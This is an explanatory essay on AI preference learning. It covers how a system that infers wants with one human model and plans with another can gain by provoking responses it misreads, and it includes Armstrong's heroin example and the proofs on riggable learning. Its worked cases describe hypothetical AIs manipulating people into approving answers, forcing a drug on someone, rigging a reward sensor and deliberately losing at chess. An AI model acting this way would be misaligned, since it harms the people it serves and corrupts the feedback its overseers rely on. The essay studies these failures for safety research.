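# When an AI learns what people want from one model of them and plans with another

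## What it means to hold two models of the same person

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. The evidence may be a demonstration, a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up or everyday behavior. Engineers use it because few goals are easy to write down. Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning* that chess is an exception, because its goal can be written as one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for any other position.

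An AI that learns what people want needs a human model to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. A human model is a rule that gives the probability of each thing a person might do in a situation. If the AI also acts around the person, it needs a human model to predict how they will respond. An engineer can use different rules for these two jobs. When the rules differ, the AI may predict a response that it will later misread as approval, and so score well by provoking it.

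### Working back from behaviour

A reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed actions and infers the reward function behind them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the example of an algorithm that watches someone wash their face and fetch a coffee, then infers what those actions were for. A robot that naively adopts the result as its own goal washes its own face and tries to drink coffee, whereas a helpful robot has the coffee ready while the person is still washing.

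IRL cannot start without an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. The crudest version has people always choosing the best option. Since people make mistakes, many algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality instead: people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in value. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to cover many kinds of feedback, the rule is

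probability of an option = exp(β × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

where β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two options whose values differ by 1, with β = 1. The better one gets a weight of e, about 2.72, against 1 for the other, so the person picks it 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 3 the better option wins 95% of the time.

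The system can use this to learn what a person wants through Bayesian updating. It gives each candidate reward function a starting probability, the prior. After each observation, it multiplies that probability by the chance of the observed behaviour under that candidate, then rescales so that the total is one. Suppose a person values either coffee 1 unit above tea or tea 1 unit above coffee, and the system starts at 50% for each. If β = 1 and the person takes coffee, the probability of "prefers coffee" rises to 73%, and a second coffee raises it to 88%. If β = 3, the first coffee alone raises it to 95%. How much the system learns from the same choice therefore depends on the human model.

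A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters fits the real person. For instance, no value of β describes somebody who drinks whatever is nearest. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild misspecification, such as a slightly wrong figure for how steeply the person discounts the future, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

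### Assistance games and training from human feedback

In plain IRL, the machine only watches the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the machine in the same world as the person and lets both act. This setup, known as CIRL, is the first version of what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share one reward function that only the person knows. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, though nobody programs in either aim.

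Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a large example in the block-building game Minecraft for *AssistanceZero*. A player and an assistant build a house together, but only the player sees the blueprint. The pair gains a point each time either one correctly places or removes a block, and loses one for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, so the assistant has to guess the design from what the player builds and tears down.

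The main attraction of such a game is that the assistant's payoff is the person's actual reward, not its estimate of that reward. But the assistant cannot see the payoff while it plays. It can only compute an expected payoff, which requires a model of the person.

The usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. First, people say which of two outputs they prefer, and engineers fit a reward model, a network that scores outputs, so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible. In Van Roy's account, the logit rule links scores to choices. For two options, this rule is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, so an output that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their comparisons. Second, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI until its outputs score highly on the reward model.

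Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment in which the first step went wrong. People compared short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. People tend to favour clips that show progress towards a goal, but the formula counts only the reward earned within a clip. The reward model therefore learned to assign value to the ladder itself, and the trained agent stalled on the top rung. The rule for interpreting people's choices was wrong, but the agent could not influence the people who made them.

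### One model or two

A system uses the inference model, Q, to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, and the planning model, P, to predict how that person will respond to its actions. The letters come from a comment by the user jessicata on a forum post by Stuart_Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. Armstrong had argued that such systems would manipulate people. jessicata tried to reconstruct how this would happen, but Armstrong rejected the reconstruction.

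Q gives the probability of a person's response given the AI's action and a reward function, while P conditions on the action alone. Averaging Q over the candidate reward functions, weighted by their prior probabilities, gives Q's forecast of what the person will do. The two models disagree where this forecast differs from P's.

In an invented example, a breakfast assistant has to choose a standing drinks order for the month for a person who is equally likely to be a coffee drinker or a tea drinker. A coffee drinker gets 3 points from coffee and 2 from tea, while a tea drinker gets 1 from tea and 0 from coffee. Both prefer their favorite by 1 point, but the coffee drinker gets more points from either drink. Before choosing, the assistant may run one trial. It can ask "coffee or tea?", or it can serve a coffee and see whether the person keeps it.

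People who are asked plainly answer as the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 predicts, but nine in ten keep a cup that is already in front of them, whatever they prefer. Pouring someone a coffee therefore reveals nothing about what they prefer, and the order that follows is worth 1.50 points on average. Asking plainly instead raises the average to 1.73.

Now suppose the assistant interprets responses with a faulty Q that ignores how the choice came about and treats keeping a cup of coffee the same as saying "coffee". After either response, it is 73% confident that the person is a coffee drinker and values the coffee order at 2.19. After the person says "tea" or refuses the cup, it values the tea order at 1.27. How it acts on these values depends on where its forecasts come from.

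| Human models in use | Score for asking | Score for pouring first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct model for both jobs | 1.73 | 1.50 | Asks |
| One wrong model for both jobs | 1.73 | 1.73 | Indifferent |
| Faulty Q for inference, accurate P for planning | 1.73 | 2.10 | Pours |

With one correct model, the assistant knows that people keep poured cups and also knows that a kept cup tells it nothing. It asks.

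An AI with one wrong model makes two mistakes that cancel out when it plans. It would misread a kept cup, but it also fails to foresee that pouring makes people keep cups, so it forecasts a 50% chance of "coffee" either way. It might pour for an unrelated reason, such as speed, and then draw a false conclusion, but it has no reason to pour *in order to* draw that conclusion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the discussion under Armstrong's post.

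With two models that disagree, the assistant still makes the first mistake but no longer makes the second. P correctly predicts a 90% chance that the person keeps the cup, and Q will count keeping it as a preference for coffee. Pouring therefore scores 0.9 × 2.19 + 0.1 × 1.27 = 2.10, compared with 1.73 for asking. The assistant pours, so its better prediction lowers the person's real average to 1.50.

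The same fault shows up in the assistant's beliefs. Before pouring, it is 50% confident that the person is a coffee drinker, yet it expects to be 68% confident afterwards. This is inconsistent, because a reasoner that expects the evidence to raise its confidence should raise it already. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and a system that forecasts with P and updates with Q can break it.

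In jessicata's formula the score of an action a is

score(a) = the sum, over responses h, of P(h | a) × V(h, a)

where V(h, a) is the value of the outcome as Q will estimate it once the response is in. P supplies the weights and Q supplies the values. An exploitable gap is an action whose effect on the person P foresees and Q misreads, in a direction that raises the score. Disagreement alone is not enough. If people sent poured cups back out of irritation, P would foresee it, Q would take it for a love of tea, and the assistant would have a reason to leave the coffee pot alone. The gap also needs an AI that grades its plans by the estimate it will hold afterwards, as this formula does.

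### Where the second model comes from

Christiano found the arrangement odd and asked in the same discussion, "Has anyone proposed using separate models in this way?" Few people propose it outright, but ordinary engineering decisions can lead to it.

One reason an AI can end up with two models of the same person is that engineers tend to build in modules. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan from before large language models: run inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make a similar division explicit, separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They count it as an advantage that engineers can plug a more capable agent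 into the same set-up. Their reward model keeps receiving fresh feedback while the agent trains, but a stronger agent may still get better at anticipating people without the reward model getting equally better at interpreting them.

The planning model does not have to be a separate program. An AI that learns by trial and error from people's reactions will come to favour whatever gets good reactions, much as if it had predicted them.

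Some recent chatbot training does include an explicit forecaster. In *CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, one language model simulates the user's replies to the assistant. A separate formula scores the whole conversation by combining task success, a rating from a second language model acting as judge, and a penalty for length. The judge grades the conversation directly instead of inferring what the user wants from their replies, so it is not quite an inference model. But the division of labour is similar, because one component predicts what the user will say and another scores how well the conversation went.

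Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) object in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* that an outside judge may track the user's own assessment poorly. Their simulated user produces a hidden rating from 1 to 5 before each reply, so one network does both the rating and the replying. On held-out conversations, the largest version's ratings correlated at about 0.45 with reference ratings assigned by another language model. Merging the two jobs therefore does not guarantee a correct model, and may only leave one wrong model in place of two that disagree.

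An AI can also end up with two models because the models that best predict behaviour are often not the ones researchers use to infer preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several human models on the moves of real Minecraft players, scoring them by cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives the real moves a higher probability. A model close to Boltzmann rationality scored 12.23 and played far too well, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes when real players finished 25%. A model that imitated recorded players scored 1.89. Anyone planning around real players would want a model much closer to the imitative one.

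In that experiment, the better predictor could also serve for inference. The researchers had given each player a blueprint, so the imitation model could learn how behaviour depends on the goal. Everyday records of behaviour don't include the person's goal. A predictor trained on them learns which responses follow which actions, but it has no variable for what the person wanted. The designer still needs a rule for inferring that from the responses, often a simple one such as Boltzmann rationality or the assumption that a thumbs-up marks a good answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes such approval signals as an imperfect proxy that tends to neglect the later effects of a decision.

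The two models can come to differ through routine maintenance. Suppose the breakfast assistant starts with one wrong model of people, which it uses both to infer what they want and to forecast what they will do. It forecasts that people will send back half of the cups it pours, but they keep nine in ten. Its engineers see the error within days and retrain the forecaster. They can't tell from the same log that the assistant is also drawing the wrong conclusions about what people want from the cups they keep, because the log records what people drank and not what they would rather have had.

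## The drug example and the dispute over it

In September 2016 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued on an online forum that an AI using inverse reinforcement learning would manipulate the people it learned from. Other researchers replied that they could not see how. Armstrong answered later that month with a small worked example, *Heroin model* (2016). In the example, an AI at first treats a person sensibly. It then correctly learns how people react to heroin and, as a result, forces the drug on the person.

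### The example

The AI can either force heroin on the person or refrain. The person then responds in one of five ways: seeking out heroin strongly, seeking it out, showing indifference, avoiding it, or avoiding it strongly. These responses have almost no value in themselves and matter only because they reveal preferences. Armstrong stipulates that the person will desperately seek more heroin after a forced dose and moderately avoid it without one.

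The AI does not know what the person wants, so it considers a range of reward functions. Five are simple and run from strong liking of the drug to strong dislike. The other 20 are compound rewards, which pair one of these attitudes for when the AI forced the drug on the person with a different one for when the AI left them alone. The AI also needs a human model, and Armstrong gives it the simplest available, in which people are rational and always do what maximizes their reward function.

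| Reward function | Score for forcing | Score for refraining | Rational behaviour after a forced dose | Rational behaviour without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike | −2 | 2 | Avoids strongly | Avoids strongly |
| Mild dislike | −1 | 1 | Avoids | Avoids |
| Strong liking | 2 | −2 | Seeks strongly | Seeks strongly |
| Compound: strong liking if forced, mild dislike if not | 2 | 1 | Seeks strongly | Avoids |

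At first the AI favours simple explanations and has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. It assigns 45% probability to strong dislike, 45% to mild dislike and 10% to everything else. Suppose all of that 10% went to strong liking, the case most favourable to the drug. Forcing would then score 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and refraining would score 1.15. Since some of the 10% belongs to less favourable candidates, forcing actually scores below −1.15 and refraining above 1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone.

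Before it acts, though, the AI learns that people desperately seek heroin after a forced dose and mildly avoid it without one. If people are rational, no simple reward function fits both facts, because someone who mildly dislikes heroin would go on avoiding it after a dose. Only the compound reward in the last row fits, so the AI becomes certain of it, and the probability it assigns to plain dislike falls from 90% to zero. Forcing now scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person.

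Armstrong blames the AI's model of the human. In the correct model, an injection overwrites what the person wanted, so everyone who gets it seeks more, and the seeking is not evidence of what they wanted beforehand. An AI with that model and the same starting probabilities could learn all the same facts without harm. Only the mild avoidance would count as evidence. Mild dislike would keep its weight of 0.45, and the compound rewards that also predict avoidance would share at most 0.10. Refraining from the injection would score 1, and forcing it would score at most (−0.45 + 0.20) ÷ 0.55, or about −0.45.

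The AI cannot discover its mistake by watching more people, because any behaviour looks rational under some compound reward (Armstrong later helped to prove a general theorem of this kind). The post therefore concludes that this AI behaves worse as it gets better at predicting people.

### A reconstruction with two models

Before Armstrong wrote out the example, Jessica Taylor, who commented on his earlier post as jessicata, had tried to work out what sort of AI he could have in mind.

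Taylor began with a case in which nothing goes wrong. There is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin. Having it is worth 5 to them if they like it and −5 if they dislike it, and going without is worth 0. After the AI gives or withholds the drug, the person says whether they like heroin, and they are right 80% of the time in both cases. An AI that uses this one model for both learning and planning values giving the drug at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1. It would learn just as much from the person's answer without giving the drug, so it doesn't give it.

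Armstrong replied that he was allowing the AI to predict what the drug would do. Taylor therefore added a second model, P, which correctly predicts that people who get heroin say they want it, and kept Q for estimating what they really want. This gave the scoring formula already applied to the breakfast assistant, in which P supplies the weights and Q the values.

Taylor gave the formula without numbers, but the numbers from the harmless case fit it. Under Q, the probability that the person will say "I like it" is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If they say it, the probability that they like heroin rises from 0.40 to 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 0.727, and the drug is worth 5 × 0.727 − 5 × 0.273 = +2.27. If they say they dislike it, the probability falls to 0.143 and the drug is worth −3.57. Weighted by Q's probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56, the two values average −1 again.

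P now supplies the weights. If P is certain that a person on heroin will say they like it, only the first value counts, and giving the drug scores +2.27. The decision changes even when P is well short of certain.

| P's chance that the person says "I like it" | Belief the AI expects to hold afterwards | Score for giving the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (same as Q) | 40% | −1.00 |
| 0.61 | 50% | 0.00 |
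| 0.80 | 61% | +1.10 |
| 1.00 | 73% | +2.27 |

A consistent reasoner would have 40% in every row of the middle column, by conservation of expected evidence. Because the stakes are equal for liking and disliking, this AI gives the drug whenever it expects to end up more than 50% confident that the person likes it. A small difference from Q's forecast can be enough, such as 0.61 instead of 0.44. If the original 40% was right, the person still loses a point on average from being given the drug in every row.

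### Why Armstrong rejected it

Armstrong replied "No, that's not it!" in the comments under his first post. In his version, Q is the assumption that people always take the best option. P predicts that a person who gets heroin will take more and that a person who doesn't won't. Both models fit a compound reward in which people like heroin if someone forces it on them, although the models seem to contradict each other. The reward need not involve the AI, because the liking could depend on some unrelated event X that happens whenever the AI forces heroin on someone and at no other time. Armstrong gave Christiano a similar case, in which someone points a gun at a person and tells them to report that they are perfectly happy. A sensible human model implies that the person is lying, while a model that assumes rationality implies that people enjoy having guns pointed at them.

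So the AI in the heroin example has one consistent model of the human. It is already certain of the compound reward when it acts, so it learns nothing from the injection. It forces the drug on the person because it is wrong about what they want. Taylor's AI, by contrast, gives the drug partly to get the answer that will follow.

The two designs differ in where the AI keeps its knowledge of how people react. Armstrong's AI runs that knowledge through its inference model, which accounts for it by adopting a compound reward. Taylor's AI keeps it in a planning model, where it doesn't have to be consistent with anything else. In the heroin example, both designs produce the same scores. Taylor's AI would predict that a person forced to take a dose would desperately seek more, and that it would interpret this as strong liking, so forcing scores 2. It would predict that the person would otherwise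 mildly avoid heroin, and that it would interpret this as mild dislike, so refraining scores 1. Taylor's AI needs only the simple reward functions to get these scores, while Armstrong's AI needs the compound ones because no simple one fits what it has learned.

Christiano argued that an AI which misreads its own influence on people will fail to foresee that influence, and so cannot exploit it. "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior," he wrote to Armstrong. The AI in the heroin example is such an agent if the behaviour is forcing the drug on someone. It foresees what the injection will do and still counts the result as a preference, because a compound reward allows both. If the behaviour is provoking evidence in order to profit from misreading it, Christiano's argument stands, and only the two-model AI does that. The difference matters when designing a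 remedy, because a rule against actions that shift the AI's expected beliefs would stop Taylor's AI in the rows of the table where it gives the drug, but would have no effect on Armstrong's.

### Whether anyone would build such an AI

Taylor objected mainly that no one, as far as Taylor knew, had advocated the two-model design. The literature on IRL and CIRL treats what a person wants as a fact about the past that the AI cannot change. Christiano said the same of Bayesian designs generally. In these designs, preferences are fixed before the AI's first action. The designer specifies how they produce behaviour, and the AI infers them from that behaviour. Armstrong replied that most proposals for value learning, probably including those that rely on human approval, violate the condition that preferences are fixed in advance, and that he had not yet seen a decent Bayesian proposal.

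The worry went back to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which describes an agent that is evenly split over whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it starts. It already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it bakes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have strongly preferred to ask. The fault is that the agent knows what the answer will be but doesn't use that knowledge to update its present values.

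The paper also describes how a skilled agent might get the answers it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, using leading questions or, in extreme cases, bribing them. To rule this out, Armstrong proposed that no action should change the agent's expected opinion about which values are correct, a principle he called conservation of expected ethics.

In the discussion under his post, Armstrong gave Christiano a milder example. A robot has to deliver something to a person's home or office, and the office trip takes more energy. Its designers have defined "wants home delivery" as "says 'home delivery' if asked". To save energy, the robot will make the person say "home delivery" if it can. Christiano thought this was a very strange way to set up the problem, and that it would be far more natural to treat the person's words as evidence of a preference they already had.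 His point is fair advice for a designer who is building a model of the person, but it is less reassuring about systems whose designers skip the model and count the approving response as success.

Somebody had in fact written the two-model formula down, about four months before the thread. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that use a reward signal to learn what a person values. Their agents have one probability distribution, B, for predicting what will happen and what signal will arrive, and another, C, for inferring values from the signal. The score of an action is

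V(a) = the sum, over states s, signals r and reward functions u, of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

As in Taylor's formula, one distribution supplies the weights and the other the values. Everitt and Hutter used a chess example to show what goes wrong with this. The agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is bad (worth −1) and one-third likely that losing is good (worth 1). It can keep the game in a neutral position, worth 0 on either view, or it can lose and also rig its reward sensor to report a 1. B correctly predicts that the rigged sensor will report a 1. Under C, a 1 after a loss proves that losing is good. So the agent scores this plan at 1 and loses on purpose.

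That agent tampers with a sensor, not a person. But Everitt and Hutter add that their framework also covers IRL if r stands for something the person does, in which case the formula differs from Taylor's only in notation. They think straightforward IRL has the same weakness. They recommended a restricted version, in which the agent may take only those actions on which B and C agree about the signal to come. So Taylor was right that nobody had advocated the unrestricted design, but Everitt and Hutter had thought it worth defining and then restricting. Separating learning from planning is also common. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which looks for the general condition under which an AI can steer its own learning, describes learning a reward function and optimising for it as typically two different processes.

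Christiano also asked why anyone would specify a separate Q. Armstrong answered that the two models were different kinds of object. P only forecasts what people will do and is useless for finding out what they value. Q is a theory of how values show up in behaviour, and might be as crude as "everything people do is rational" or "everything people do is random". Christiano then asked why the AI should not plan with Q, since a theory of how values produce behaviour also makes forecasts. He argued that an AI with a bad Q would perform badly anyway, and that adding a second model did not sound promising. Armstrong did not reply to this in the thread.

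On Taylor's numbers Christiano is plainly right about the incentive. An AI that plans with Q scores the drug at −1 and leaves it alone. The trouble is that its forecasts are poor, and visibly so. Q expects 44% of people to say they like heroin after a dose. Even if every single person liked it, Q would expect only 80% to say so. If nearly everyone says so, the engineers will notice. They can improve the forecasts alone, as the breakfast assistant's engineers did, and end up with the two-model AI. Or they can give Q more freedom until it fits, and if they do that by adding compound rewards, they get the AI in the heroin example. Taylor saw something of the kind coming, and asked Armstrong whether he was worried that the model would predict badly and that the AI would replace it over time. (Whether a single agent that does both jobs escapes the problem was still in dispute in 2020, when the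 researcher Rohin Shah argued it out with Armstrong.)

### A reward and the same reward minus 1,000

The most damaging objection to the heroin example concerns the figures 2 and 1. A commenter on *Heroin model* pointed out that the person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them. Their behaviour can show what they prefer after a forced dose and what they prefer without one, but not which of the two situations they would rather be in. Suppose the compound reward that the AI settles on were 1,000 lower for every outcome that follows a forced dose. A rational person would behave exactly as before, but forcing would score −998 and the AI would refrain. The AI could learn either version, depending on its prior, so the example does not determine what it will do.

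Armstrong agreed that adding a constant to a reward function, or subtracting one, makes no difference to behaviour. He suggested that some way of putting reward functions on a common scale might also work for the two halves of a compound reward function. The commenter proposed comparing the halves by looking at what people do. Suppose the liking depends on an event X that accompanies the injection. A rational person who is better off with X will try to bring it about, and one who is worse off by 1,000 will try to prevent it. If people do neither, the AI should treat the two halves as equally good, and then it has no reason to cause X.

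Armstrong also explained that the 2 came from picturing the AI judging the size of a reward by how hard people pursue it, so desperate seeking meant a large reward. The commenter asked why desperate seeking should show that having heroin is wonderful, when it could equally show that being without it is terrible. Armstrong called that a good point.

The objection defeats the claim that this AI *will* force heroin on people, but it doesn't make the AI safe, because the decision about injecting someone depends on an arbitrary constant in the AI's prior. The commenter's method helps most when people can anticipate an outcome. People resist forced injections, so an AI that counted their resistance as evidence would reach the right answer. If nobody notices an outcome, the method makes the AI indifferent to it, and the AI may cause it for some trivial convenience.

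This objection does not apply to Taylor's two-model numbers, because there the person reports whether heroin is better for them than no heroin, which is the comparison at issue. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of having heroin would turn someone who likes the drug into someone who hates it, and Q would predict that they say so.

### Changed tastes and mistaken choices

Some readers of the post denied that the person in the example makes any mistake. They said that heroin changes what people want, so someone who wants it only after a dose is acting reasonably both before and after. One reader imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms, so that people would gain nothing by starting it but would be better off continuing once they had.

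The reply in the discussion was that the person's behaviour would be the same whether the injection replaced their preferences or they had a compound preference all along. Observing the person's behaviour cannot show which description is right, so the AI needs prior assumptions about what counts as a change or an error. Treating every such pattern as suspect would not work either. If the person were given a single sock instead of heroin and went looking for another, the formal structure would be the same, but giving them the sock could be perfectly acceptable. Telling the AI not to manipulate people would not help, because by its own assessment it is only acting on the person's desires.

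The readers have a point about the word "irrational", and Armstrong's correction doesn't depend on that word, since it assumes the injection overwrites what the person wanted. But their point doesn't justify the AI's decision. A person who keeps taking the withdrawal drug is choosing well, but was still better off before the first dose. Their later choices are evidence about whether to supply the next dose, but provide little evidence about whether to give the first, which is the decision the AI faces.

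Armstrong and the commenter on *Heroin model* also disagreed about what such an AI would aim for. Armstrong said it would aim to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter thought this misleading, since the AI might create addicts even if they demanded twice as much heroin as it could supply. Armstrong answered that heroin was only a first step. Once the person was addicted, the AI could ask whether their true reward function was r and promise heroin for a yes. A rational person would not misstate what they want from life for one dose, so an AI that assumes people are rational would believe the answer, whatever r was.

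The commenter predicted that a precise version of this would have a visible flaw, probably the constant of 1,000 again. The result also depends on which of the two AIs is asking. An AI with a separate planning model can foresee that the addict will say yes to anything, so it can choose the r that is easiest to satisfy and get a yes. An AI with a single model cannot foresee all those yeses and still learn from each one. To foresee them, it would first have to conclude that the person really does want whatever the AI happens to ask about, which is another compound reward.

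## Proofs about when an AI can steer what it learns

Much of the dispute over the drug example was about which AI each person had in mind. Armstrong later worked with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind on definitions broad enough to cover many designs. They study an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it, so the AI can optimise the feedback a person gives it. They work out when such an AI can steer what it learns, and what it may do if it can.

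### Learning and forecasting as separate parts

In their setting, the AI alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation, and stops after a fixed number of turns. The whole record of actions and observations is a history. A learning process takes a complete history and returns a probability for each candidate reward function. A separate prior gives a probability to each possible environment, meaning a rule for which observation comes after which action, and is used to predict which histories will follow from the AI's actions.

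The definition does not require the learning to be sensible. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), Armstrong's introduction to the paper, describes an AI that needs to know whether people prefer cake or death. The AI writes one of the two words on the ground and then treats that word as the answer. This still counts as a learning process because it turns a history into a belief about rewards.

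The AI scores a policy by Taylor's formula, using whole histories instead of single responses. V(h) is now the value of a history h averaged over the reward functions, weighted by the beliefs that the learning process returns for h. The two-model AI is a special case where the learning process is updating with Q.

V is a function that scores histories, so an AI that steers its learning behaves exactly like an AI that has V as a fixed goal. Because nobody can tell the two apart by their behaviour, the paper judges the learning process instead.

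### A child asks about a career

The paper's running example is a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets 10 points for settling on it and 1 for settling on medicine. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the child expects of the parents | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Kind of learning |
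|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is riggable if the AI can shift the expected result through its actions. In the bottom row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The exact definition averages the candidate reward functions, weighted by the AI's final beliefs. Learning is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the AI's forecast of that average is the same for every policy it might follow. In the top two rows, the forecast is half banker and half doctor, whichever parent the child asks.

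An unriggable process still lets the AI decide how much to learn. Suppose a coin toss has determined the reward function, and the AI can choose whether to look at the coin. If it looks, it becomes certain, and if it doesn't, it stays at 50-50. The expected belief is 50-50 in both cases. Turning the coin to heads would change the expected belief, so the definition of unriggable rules that out.

Uninfluenceable learning is stricter. The environment alone must determine the reward function, or at least the probability of each possible one, and the AI's beliefs must follow from its evidence about which environment it is in. In the top row, the parents have already agreed, so the child only learns which of two worlds is real. A person's preferences can be part of the environment in this sense. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) translates a related framework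 by Everitt and Hutter into these terms. Their framework has a separate variable for the user's true reward function, which to the AI is another unknown fact about the world.

The middle row fails the stricter test. Suppose the environment determined the right career for all four combinations of answers. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would have said, so banking must be right even if he would have said "doctor". But in that case, a child who asks the father instead becomes certain of medicine, so medicine must also be right. This contradicts the assumption that the environment determines one right career for each combination.

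Neither property makes the learning accurate. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI that picks a guard at random and believes the answer is learning properly in the formal sense, although it may have asked the liar. The learning is riggable if the AI instead works out which guard is truthful before asking, even though this sounds more careful. If it foresees an inconvenient answer, it can stop investigating or take control of the truthful guard before asking.

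### What a fixed fact guarantees

Armstrong and colleagues prove that all uninfluenceable learning is unriggable. If the learning is uninfluenceable, the AI's belief in a reward function is the sum, over all environments, of each environment's probability times the chance that the reward function is correct in that environment. Evidence changes only the probabilities of the environments, and by conservation of expected evidence, the AI cannot expect those to move in any particular direction. Its expected future belief therefore equals its current belief, whichever plan it follows.

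Christiano had defended Bayesian designs on much the same ground. (Whether assistance games are uninfluenceable in practice is a separate dispute.)

An "uninfluenceable" AI cannot rig what it learns, but it can still have reason to manipulate people. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an AI that is certain, whatever happens, that its reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles. It has nothing left to learn, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The AI in *Heroin model* is another case, since it learns the compound reward by ordinary Bayesian updating.

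The commenter concluded that this line of mathematics was probably a dead end unless researchers added constraints, perhaps by modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. That seems too harsh, because the condition does remove the incentive to tamper with learning, although it doesn't help when an AI has learned the wrong goal without tampering or when its goal includes people's reactions.

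### Equal averages can hide a reversal

Unriggable learning can go badly wrong if it is not also uninfluenceable. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its reward function gives it a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. If it does this and then plays white, it scores a point if black wins.

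The AI has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win whether or not it makes the swap. The swap therefore doesn't change the averages, and the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI makes the swap and then loses on purpose.

In a comment on Armstrong's comparison of the formalisms, the researcher Ryan Carey suggested an interpretation from the study of cause and effect. Learning would be unriggable if the AI's decision has no effect on the reward function on average, and uninfluenceable if it has no effect in any individual case. In the chess example, the swap changes the reward function in every game, but the changes cancel out when averaged over the two outcomes of the coin flip.

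Armstrong and colleagues still prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that makes the same forecasts and has the same average reward function after every history, if they can use a large enough set of environments. The two processes also lead to the same best behaviour. The proof works because there are usually far more possible environments than histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing each environment's reward function.

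For each environment, the construction starts with the AI's initial average reward function. It then adds every update that the environment would produce, including updates from questions the AI never asks. Because the learning is unriggable, the updates from unasked questions average out to zero, leaving only the update from the question the AI did ask.

The child whose parents answer independently starts with an average of half the banker function and half the doctor function. Each "banker" answer adds half the banker function and subtracts half the doctor function. If both parents would say "banker", the result is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, or 14.5 points. If they would disagree, the updates cancel and leave the starting average, or 5.5 points. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks these two cases are equally likely, and their average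 is 10 points, the value of banking.

The averages match, but the reward functions attached to the worlds are invented. For example, nobody proposed that the child should work against medicine at half strength. Other reward functions would work equally well, such as double reward for a career that both parents favour and no reward for anything if they disagree.

Sometimes the environments have to be invented too. Suppose the parents write down their answers beforehand, and the child picks a parent and then sees both answers. The child then knows which of the four worlds it is in, so the construction needs 12 more environments, in which picking a parent changes what the parents have already written. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 post by Armstrong, gives a more intuitive story for the original version, in which a ghost with firm opinions about careers possesses whichever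 parent the child asks, so either parent gives the ghost's answer.

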